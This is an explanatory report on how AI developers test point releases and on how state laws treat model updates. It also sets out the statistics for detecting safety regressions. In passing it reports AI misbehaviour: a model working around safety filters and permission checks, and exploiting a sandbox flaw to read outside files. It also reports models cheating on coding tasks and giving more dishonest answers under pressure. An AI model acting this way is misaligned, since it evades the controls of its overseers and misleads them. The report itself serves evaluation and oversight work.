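In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with numerical triggers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model with the full set of duties.

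The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also created a category for smaller changes, called a "covered model derivative". The category included an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, and a copy with capabilities changed without fine-tuning, for example by adding tools or removing safeguards. The bill would clearly have covered Update C. Update A would have been either a derivative or a new covered model, depending on how much training it involved.

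SB 1047 set stricter safety requirements than the laws that followed, but required less paperwork for updates. Before releasing a covered model or a derivative, the developer had to have assessed whether the covered model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon. It had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and it could not release anything that posed an unreasonable risk. But it didn't have to file a new compliance statement for a derivative if it had already filed one for the original model.

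The bill left some doubt about how much retesting a derivative needed. A developer had to carry out an assessment before each release, but the assessment was of the covered model, so the developer might have relied on its earlier results. But the bill also required a written testing procedure that evaluated whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk and addressed the effects of later modifications. A developer that never tested its derivatives would have struggled to meet that requirement.

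Developers can tell before a training run whether it will cross a computing threshold, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be as dangerous. The same objection applies to small updates, since the fine-tuning that made GPT-4o misaligned in Betley and colleagues' experiment used far less computing power than either threshold.

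Read literally, the cost condition also meant that a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Cheaper fine-tuning, which must include many routine updates, would then have produced neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since the definition would have covered a new tool but not a cheap change to the weights.

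A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as models grow. For a model trained with 10²⁷ calculations, a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ is 3% of the original training computation. The EU's rough indicator for companies that modify someone else's model is a third of the original, which for that model would be 11 times the fixed threshold. SB 1047 dealt with this by having a state agency revise both computing thresholds every year from 2027.

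SB 53 dropped most of this approach. The law firm ZwillGen lists requirements that were left out, including annual audits, safety procedures before training and penalties based on computing costs. The newer law has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, which creates uncertainty when one company modifies another's model. An article in Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which uses the Chinese model Qwen. If the computing used in Qwen's original training counts towards Airbnb's total, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning the model for customer service. If it doesn't, companies could deploy modified models near the frontier with little oversight.

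### Federal action

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments and on requests. One request led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it does not legally require anyone to retest a model after an update.

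A national law could change the state rules considerably. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White say New York's act is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state laws with comprehensive federal legislation. The Illinois act lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, if it includes equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. The federal standard doesn't need an equivalent rule on modified models, so a developer could satisfy the Illinois act by following a standard with a weaker trigger for updates, or possibly none.

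## What do developers test when they ship a point release?

Developers reran some automated safety tests for each of seven point releases between August 2025 and September 2026, but differed on whether to repeat the slower and more expensive tests. Anthropic repeated nearly its full set of tests for Claude Fable 5.1, while Google DeepMind relied on the previous model's results to conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash was unlikely to be dangerously capable.

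### Seven releases compared

Anthropic described its tests of Claude Opus 4.1 in *System Card Addendum* (2025) and of Claude Fable 5.1 in *System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers an August update to two models in ChatGPT, and xAI's *Model Card* (2026) covers Grok 4.6. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) cover successive models in Google's faster, cheaper Flash line. All seven releases have a card, so testing probably looks more thorough here than it is for updates in general.

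| Release | Stated relation to an earlier model | New tests | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Incremental improvement on Opus 4 | Automated tests of capabilities, refusals and behaviour | Outside assessments of Opus 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | Based on 3.5 Flash | Automated safety tests, human red-teaming, extra hacking tests | Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on dangerous capabilities |
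| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August 2026 | Updated ChatGPT versions with the same names | Tests of safety and dangerous capabilities | The design of the existing safeguards |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Extends Grok 4.5 with longer supplemental training | Automated tests of capabilities, refusals and behaviour | Nothing stated |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Based on 3.6 Flash | Automated safety tests, human red-teaming, assessment of every dangerous-capability domain | Nothing stated on dangerous capabilities |
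| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | New model succeeding Fable 5 | Nearly the full set, including human-run biology tests | Parts of the argument in the August Risk Report |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Based on 3.7 Flash | Automated safety tests, human red-teaming, a check for new dangerous capabilities | 3.7 Flash's result on dangerous capabilities |

The cards also differ in how much they reveal about who did the testing and on which version.

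| Release | Outside evaluation | Version tested | Card published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No new government testing | Near-identical versions for a blackmail test, otherwise not stated | On release |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | None named | Not stated | July 2026, no day given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | No separate section | The August versions | On release |
| Grok 4.6 | Unnamed evaluators for hacking, Scale AI for some refusals | Final checkpoint unless stated | On release, corrected five days later |
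| Gemini 3.7 Flash | None named | Not stated | August 2026, no day given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | METR and others | Final checkpoint unless stated | On release |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None named | Not stated | September 2026, no day given |

Some developers did more than their policies required. Anthropic's policy in August 2025 did not require new catastrophic-risk tests for Opus 4.1 because the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4. Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests but skipped human uplift studies and expert red-teaming. OpenAI assessed its August update for dangerous capabilities even though the models kept their names. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, continued to use the earlier versions, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" then referred to two models.

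Google DeepMind's decisions match its policy's wording. In the cards for 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash, it explained that neither model had "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the domains its framework covers. It gave 3.7 Flash its own assessment but didn't explain in the card how that model differed from the other two. Each release raised the version number by 0.1, so customers couldn't have guessed from the names which one Google DeepMind would test most.

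### Worse results that didn't stop a release

Six of the seven cards report at least one safety result that got worse, and the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash reports a slightly worse tone. A developer that runs dozens of tests will see some scores fall by chance, so it has to decide which declines matter.

In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of messages from the new GPT-5.6 Sol complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model, a decline too large to dismiss as chance. But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm. It launched the model and promised to investigate why the results differed. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use would have been much lower. Still, a short trial with real users could miss failures that mainly affect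 a small number of vulnerable people.

Grok 4.6 had mixed results compared with Grok 4.5. The success rate of xAI's standard jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but the success rate of attacks in StrongREJECT, a public set, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. The rate of dishonest answers under pressure also rose, from 0.67% to 1.90%. The rates remained low. The model card published at launch had wrong figures for several results, including dishonesty and self-harm, which had both worsened. xAI corrected them five days later.

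### A thorough case: Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic published more than 200 pages on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights but have different safeguards. It tested Mythos to measure what the model could do and Fable to measure what ordinary users would get. The tests covered weapons, AI research, hacking, refusals, agents and alignment. For biology and chemistry, Anthropic used both automated tests and tests run by people.

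The new model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, it did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, so whether the update looked like an improvement depended on which model it was compared with. The model handled harmful requests better when given the safety instructions from the system prompt of Anthropic's chat app, so a later edit to that prompt could make some of the app's results out of date.

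Anthropic found some problems outside its standard tests. When its own staff used the model, monitoring caught it working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. An outside testing partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated environment to read files beyond it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. A developer that ran only fixed sets of questions would probably have missed both problems.

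The extra work didn't settle every question. On a test of its ability to run covert influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk level. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had probably become too easy and used simulated targets instead of people. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. METR's outside tests were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research remained low.

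Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It did so because models had recently misbehaved during hacking tests, not because of a score. Rerunning the old tests on the new model might not have led to that change.

However, Fable 5.1 isn't a typical minor update. Anthropic described it as a new model and its most capable so far, so the company's policy would probably have required a published analysis anyway. The case is better evidence of how much testing a company can finish for a point release than of how much it usually does.

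### A thin case: Gemini 3.8 Flash

Gemini 3.8 Flash's card covers dangerous capabilities in one paragraph. Google DeepMind had assessed 3.7 Flash the previous month and found that the model reached none of the capability levels in the company's framework. Its assessments of 3.8 Flash showed no meaningful gain, so it was confident that the new model was also unlikely to reach any of them. The paragraph includes no test names or scores.

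The reference model, 3.7 Flash, was close to some of those levels. Google DeepMind had found that it reached the "alert threshold", an early warning below the critical level, for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the weapons tests, some experts got accurate, usable information from the model for every stage of both scenarios. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the critical level because the average scores were modest and experts had to steer it to some of the details. A small gain could matter for a model this near a threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum warns.

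Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had run extra hacking tests on 3.6 Flash because previous models had reached the alert threshold. The 3.8 card mentions no extra hacking tests, although 3.7 Flash had reached the same threshold. Such tests may have been among the assessments the card mentions but doesn't describe.

At launch, Google also promoted a Cyber version for security work. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that staff used it to find a critical vulnerability in under two hours, when such a discovery usually takes months. This is consistent with the card, because 3.7 Flash might have found the vulnerability too and the Cyber version has looser safeguards. But readers would need the two models' hacking scores to judge whether the gain was immaterial.

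Google DeepMind did run new tests of everyday safety. On an automated test in several languages, the rate of policy violations was 5.4 percentage points higher than for 3.7 Flash, which Google DeepMind called a slight regression. Staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Specialists outside the development team also red-teamed the model manually and found content safety similar or better. Google DeepMind tested everyday safety more than Anthropic did for Opus 4.1, whose abridged refusal tests were only in English and would have missed a problem in other languages.

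The cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash describe the manual review and the red-teaming in almost identical sentences, so it is hard to tell how much work each release received. The 3.8 card refers readers to the 3.7 card for how Google DeepMind evaluates content safety, and the 3.7 card refers to the 3.6 card, which refers to the 3.5 card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. The 3.8 card also has no result for reward hacking, on which the model did badly in Gray Swan's outside tests.

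Small changes may also have added up. The rate of unjustified refusals rose by 0.25 points in 3.6 Flash, 0.84 in 3.7 and 1.1 in 3.8, or about 2.2 points in total. That total does not appear in any of the cards, and it is only a rough guide because Google DeepMind revises these tests between cards.

### Why developers carry results over

OpenAI used an early version of the argument in December 2024 for o1, its first full reasoning model. According to *Scope of testing*, a repost of part of the system card, OpenAI ran its external red-teaming and its tests for catastrophic risk on a "near-final" checkpoint. It then did more post-training on the same base model, which improved how well o1 followed instructions and formatted its answers. OpenAI determined that the earlier results still applied. It ran its tests of refusals, chain-of-thought safety and languages on the version it released.

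This split is reasonable if light post-training changes behaviour more than ability. According to the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI did the same with a small coding model, testing behaviour on the final checkpoint and dangerous capabilities on one from shortly before release. The weakness in OpenAI's case is that following instructions also helps a model complete long tasks, where it can fail by ignoring a requirement or using the wrong format. OpenAI could have addressed this by publishing a few capability scores from both checkpoints.

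Repeating an expensive human study adds little if the update is no more capable than the reference model in the relevant domain, so the case for reusing earlier results is strongest when the update is clearly weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was less capable. By July 2026 that reason no longer applied to the Flash line, because Gemini 3.6 Flash outscored its reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on every benchmark in its card for which both had a score. On a test of machine-learning engineering, it scored 63.9%, compared with 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind therefore had to argue that these gains didn't extend to the domains in its framework. That could be true of biology, but the framework also covers automated AI research, and skill at machine-learning engineering seems directly relevant to that.

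When Anthropic released Opus 4.1, it gave more evidence that the gains were small. The model solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4, and an average of 18.4 of 42 hard programming problems, compared with 16.6. It did slightly worse than Opus 4 on several AI research tasks. Anthropic also simulated 1,160 conversations to look for large changes in behaviour. Cooperation with serious misuse fell by about 25%, while some measures of reward hacking got slightly worse. From these results, Anthropic concluded that the government assessments of Opus 4 were still relevant.

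Rerunning a test can also expose a mistake in the reference model's results. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible coding tasks when told not to. While preparing the Opus 4.1 card, it found the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 scored 18%, so cheating would have appeared to more than triple if Anthropic had compared that score with the old figure.

A developer that reuses earlier results also keeps the limits of the original tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card Addendum* says that, before releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company had added tests for emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for signs of psychosis or mania. If it had relied on the original GPT-5 results, it would have had no baseline for either problem.

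Developers sometimes apply one configuration's test results to another. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a model that can work as a single agent or as several together. xAI tested it mostly in the single-agent mode, although several agents might do more damage or might catch each other's mistakes.

Critics also question how developers interpret their comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not extend capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that some reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons that the card's own findings call into question. It also argues that Anthropic paid too little attention to a decline in the model's resistance to attacks when it used a computer. The critique doesn't claim that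 Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

### The Financial Times report on OpenAI's testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Some testers of the forthcoming o3 model had less than a week. Former staff also complained that OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released.

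OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were essentially the same as the released models. A few days later, it made a similar case for automated evaluations in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Public records support parts of the report. miclchen notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its March 2023 launch, though this doesn't mean that testing lasted seven months. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, and the following February it tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5.

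But the records don't show a steady decline. METR had longer with o3 and GPT-5 in 2025 than with o1-preview. Some testers could still have had less than a week with o3, as the Financial Times reported, because OpenAI gives different groups different access. The records also don't show how long OpenAI's own staff spent testing.

OpenAI's defence depends on how much its models changed after testing. For o1, the company said that the later changes were incremental and that the versions were nearly the same, but it didn't publish measurements of the difference, so outsiders had to trust its description.

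Other developers have also given evaluators little time. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before the model's release in September 2025. Anthropic called this "fairly short notice".

### Missing and late system cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said the model wouldn't get one because it was not a frontier model. The next day OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings on catastrophic risk "with each frontier model release". On OpenAI's reading, the promise didn't cover GPT-4.1, so whether the company publishes these findings for a new model can depend on how it defines "frontier".

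OpenAI had a reasonable argument on dangerous capabilities. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT a month later, the company's head of safety systems said it was no more intelligent than o3, which did have a system card. But a model can have new faults in its behaviour without being the most capable. A short addendum could have reported those faults without repeating the tests for catastrophic risk.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company explained that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model's safety. Users may expect faults in a model labeled experimental, but the label doesn't stop them from using it for something harmful.

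xAI took longer. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that the company claimed to have run internal evaluations. Microsoft's *Grok 4* dates the model's release to July 9, 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the date August 20, six weeks later. Microsoft's own evaluation found Grok 4 less aligned than other models that it offered directly to customers, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Customers who chose the model in its first weeks did so without xAI's results.

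xAI has since been more prompt, publishing the Grok 4.6 card on the day of release. That card also appeared before the model reached Grok's consumer apps, so most of the public could have read the results before using it.

Developers may test an update before release even if they publish the results afterward. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 to respond better to people in distress, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. It published the safety results 24 days later in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so outsiders couldn't examine the evidence until then.

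### What system cards leave out

If a card doesn't mention a test, the developer may not have run it, or may have run it without publishing the result. Company policies and contracts with evaluators can keep results private, especially results that describe a working attack. The seven cards are therefore better evidence of which tests developers ran than of which they didn't.

Even published results can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* (2025) gives updated safety scores, but the software developer and blogger Willison complained in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* that it barely explains what the tests contain beyond category names such as "extremism". A reader can see that a score changed without knowing what kind of answer caused the change.

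Cards also contain errors, and fixing them can take weeks. Anthropic published the correct cheating rate for Opus 4 on August 5, 2025, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model kept the wrong figure until September 2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 needed corrections two days after release, partly because some graphs gave the wrong model name. Most of these mistakes were minor, and developers deserve some credit for listing them. Outsiders cannot find similar mistakes in results that a company keeps private.

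Updates without a card usually leave even less evidence of testing, but the August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 includes scores for two earlier updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, made in May and June. In the category for sexual content involving minors, the share of acceptable answers was 99.1% after the May update, 93.9% after the June update and 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared Sol only with the June version and found no statistically significant difference. The card doesn't say when the tests were run, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had the June result before it shipped the June update.

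Changes to prompts, tools and serving software rarely get even that much. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises a detailed card for each frontier model. That promise would not have covered the July 2025 software update that led Grok to praise Hitler, because xAI hadn't released a new model.

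## Can a short retest detect a change that matters?

A short retest can detect a moderate change in common behaviour with a few hundred prompts. Detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 prompts per version, and no practical number of prompts would reveal a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. Frequent releases also produce more false alarms, and small losses in safety can build up from one update to the next.

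### "No significant difference" doesn't mean "as safe"

Suppose a reference model gives harmful answers to 3 of 300 test prompts, and its update gives harmful answers to 6 of another 300. Chance could easily produce this doubling in the measured rate, from 1% to 2%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of almost three. The developer could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the update might be several times as likely to give a harmful answer.

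An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing has changed and looks for strong evidence against that assumption. The fewer prompts a developer runs, the less evidence it can find, so a weak test makes it easier for a worse model to pass. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than the standard one. A developer could run one in four steps:

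1. Choose a margin in advance, meaning a rise in harmful answers that it would not accept.
2. Test the reference model and the update under the same conditions.
3. Calculate the upper confidence limit for the rise, the largest increase that reasonably fits the data.
4. Pass the update only if that limit is below the margin.

In the example, the upper limit is about 2.6 points, so the update would fail a two-point margin even though the measured rise was one point. The developer would have to run more prompts to show that the update was acceptable.

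In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varied the share of it that was harmful, and tested whether the models' behaviour changed on other subjects. In one comparison he detected no change in how often a model sought more resources or influence than its task needed, and he could show that any change was within about three points either way. In others he couldn't rule out a change of five points, so he reported only that he had detected no change. With his set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest change he could reliably detect was between 11 and 23 points.

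A comparison can also be inconclusive. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the agreement scores of AI essay graders across five version changes. None of the changes passed the test for equivalence. In four cases the score had demonstrably changed, but the fifth result was too uncertain to show whether it had. A developer should treat an uncertain safety result as a reason to test further, not as a pass.

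The right margin depends on how much extra harm is tolerable, which statistics can't determine. A rise of one percentage point in the rate of harmful answers means 10,000 more of them for every million harmful requests. That might be tolerable for mild profanity but not for help with a pathogen. The EU code's benchmark condition requires a model to score no higher than its reference, within a negligible margin of error. This resembles a non-inferiority test without a stated margin.

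### How many prompts a retest needs

For two separate sets of independent prompts, a standard approximation for the number needed per version is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ is the new one. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the expression in brackets is 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is about 2,300.

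The lower half of the table applies to non-inferiority tests. Its figures give the update an 80% chance of passing if both versions fail 1% of the time. The factor is 6.18 instead of 7.85 because only a rise in the failure rate counts against the update.

| What the developer wants to do | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% | 430 |
| Detect a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
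| Detect a rise in harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| Show that any rise is below 1 point | 1,200 |
| Show that any rise is below 0.5 points | 4,900 |
| Show that any rise is below 0.1 points | 122,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. Kaplan's example fits the same formula. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

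Writing a few thousand independent chat prompts takes much more work than running them. A developer can produce thousands of prompts by rewording a few hundred, but a model that answers one wording badly will often answer the others badly too. In Kaplan's data, this overlap multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the number of prompts needed from 2,300 to as many as 6,900. Kaplan therefore argues that the eight questions in Betley and colleagues' experiment on insecure code count as only eight independent units, however many answers the team collected.

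A model that sometimes fails can also get a perfect score. If it fails 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test, assuming the trials are independent. A perfect score on 300 trials therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Low rates still matter when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

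### Giving both versions the same prompts

A developer can often detect a change with fewer prompts by giving both versions the same ones. If each version gets a different set, differences in difficulty between the sets add noise to the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. With shared prompts, the developer can count only the "flips", where one version passes and the other fails. If nothing has changed, flips in each direction should be about equally common.

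Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, developed a version of this test at Amazon for models that a company has made cheaper to run. In their example, both versions answer about half the questions correctly and 10% of the results flip. Pairing then cuts the variance to a fifth, so the test needs only a fifth as many questions for the same precision. In one experiment, they stored part of a model's working memory at lower numerical precision, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points across about 25,000 questions. The paired test clearly detected a loss, but by a rough calculation, a test that treated the two scores as independent could not have distinguished it from chance.

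The saving is smaller and less certain when harmful answers are rare. Suppose the rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 2%. If the update fails on every prompt that the reference model failed, plus an equal number of new ones, about 780 shared prompts are enough. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, the developer still needs about 2,300. The developer won't know which case applies until it has run the test.

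A flipped score doesn't prove that a model has changed, even with settings that should make its answers identical every time. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model and 1.3% of its scores flipped. Changing the serving software or hardware flipped up to 2.8%, because small rounding errors can alter an answer. Developers can reduce the noise from random answers by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and that averaging could reveal differences several times smaller.

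Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose results never flip. On one large benchmark, they could remove almost half the questions while keeping more than 85% of the flips caused by compression. This is riskier for safety tests, because a prompt that the reference model always refuses adds nothing as long as the update refuses it too, but it's also where a new failure would matter most. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal for which right answers an update will turn wrong, so a developer can't count on identifying them in advance.

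The comparison works only if nothing else changes. In Kaplan's experiments, readings of the same model on different servers varied by up to about three points, more than many of the changes a retest would look for. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that all five version changes to AI graders altered how severely they marked. A developer therefore needs to keep the reference model available, run both versions on the same system and use one grader for all the answers.

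### Many tests produce many false alarms

Suppose an unchanged model takes 20 independent tests, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline. The chance of passing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the model fails at least one test 64% of the time. A developer that ran these tests on 13 releases a year would get about 13 false alarms. Staff who see false alarms this often may start ignoring real declines.

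The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test has a false alarm rate of 0.25%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 4,400 prompts per version instead of 2,300. If the developer still uses 2,300, its chance of detecting the rise falls from 80% to about 41%. Such corrections can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction.

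With many non-inferiority tests, the problem is instead that an unchanged model will probably fail at least one. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance of passing all 20 to 80% requires about 3,100 prompts per test for a one-point margin, compared with 1,200 for a single test. A developer may be tempted to rerun failed tests until they pass. An update whose true rise equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt but about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five. The rule for reruns should therefore be in writing before the first result arrives.

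Combining results into one score reduces false alarms but can hide a serious problem. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling is best for detecting a decline that affects many tasks, while looking for the largest single drop is best when only one task is affected. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven traits in a model he had fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. The overall score fell by only 2.6 points, within the noise, even though the self-interest score worsened by about 18. A safety retest therefore needs a separate result for each serious risk.

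### Small losses can add up

Suppose a developer accepts an update if its rate of harmful answers is less than two percentage points above the previous version's, and twelve updates in a row each raise the rate by one point. With precise enough tests, all twelve pass, and the last model's rate is 12 percentage points higher than the original's. At OpenAI's recent pace, twelve updates could take less than a year.

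A fixed reference model prevents this. The second update would fail because its rise would be exactly two points, and a pass requires a rise of less than two. The accumulated loss also becomes easier to detect as it grows. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 prompts per version, but detecting a rise from 1% to 4% takes only about 420.

Comparing an update only with the fixed reference can miss the loss of an earlier improvement. If one update cuts harmful answers from 5% to 1%, the next could return to 5% and still match the reference. The developer can avoid this by also comparing each update with the previous version. It should choose a new fixed reference only after a full assessment, since otherwise it could switch references whenever the accumulated increase in harmful answers became uncomfortably large.

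A fixed baseline also helps outsiders detect silent updates. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, which the provider can point to a new version of the model. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

### Can a smaller test set replace the full one?

Running fewer questions saves money but makes the scores less accurate. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, tested several methods on 70 benchmarks. Their own method, BestRand, runs a few cheap models on a larger pool of questions and draws many random subsets from that pool. It keeps the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for text benchmarks and for agent benchmarks,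 in which a model carries out tasks.

| Share of questions kept | Text, random subset | Text, BestRand | Agent, random subset | Agent, BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Most random subsets work fairly well, but a few produce much larger errors. Ling and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the similarity between models. A subset that is too easy for one model is too easy for nearly all of them, so testing more models doesn't fix the problem. These errors matter less in a retest, because errors shared by the reference model and the update largely cancel when the developer compares the two.

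Other methods skip whole benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation, so a model's scores on a few benchmarks can be used to estimate the rest. Estimates from five benchmarks had a median error of 3.9 points. For newly released models, the median error was 4.8 points with five known scores and 2.6 points with ten.

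A median error of four or five points makes the method unsuitable for judging most point releases. The coding gain in Update A, for example, was three points. The reliability of the predictions also varied about 40-fold between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a predictable score doesn't make a benchmark unnecessary, since running it can still show where a model fails.

Predictions are also less accurate for newer and stronger models, which most need testing. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks and found them much less accurate for models stronger than those used to build the methods. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that results for newer models were harder to predict than results for randomly selected models, whichever method chose the benchmarks.

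There is good reason to doubt that these methods work for rare, dangerous behaviour. They estimate averages, and an error of three percentage points is tolerable when a model scores 60% but far too large when the harmful rate is 1%. If a developer cut a set of 2,300 prompts to 230, it would expect only two or three failures from a model that fails 1% of the time. Its chance of detecting a rise to 2% would drop from 80% to roughly 14%. The theory behind BestRand also excludes models that get every question right or every question wrong, and models often score close to perfect on refusal tests.

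Prediction also works because capabilities tend to rise together, but an update can damage one kind of refusal while leaving mathematics and coding unchanged, and general benchmarks would not detect the damage. A predicted score is more promising as a warning. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attach a 90% range to each prediction, and a developer could investigate any result outside it. The range would also help define an "unexpectedly significant" gain, a term in OpenAI's policy.

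Some researchers study rare behaviour directly instead of shrinking ordinary tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt is to produce the behaviour and uses the most dangerous prompts to forecast behaviour at a larger scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer methods, some using a model's internal activations. These methods could make a retest more sensitive to known kinds of failure, but the developer still has to decide which behaviour to look for.

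### What more prompts can't fix

A larger sample makes a measurement more precise, but it doesn't help if the test no longer measures the right thing.

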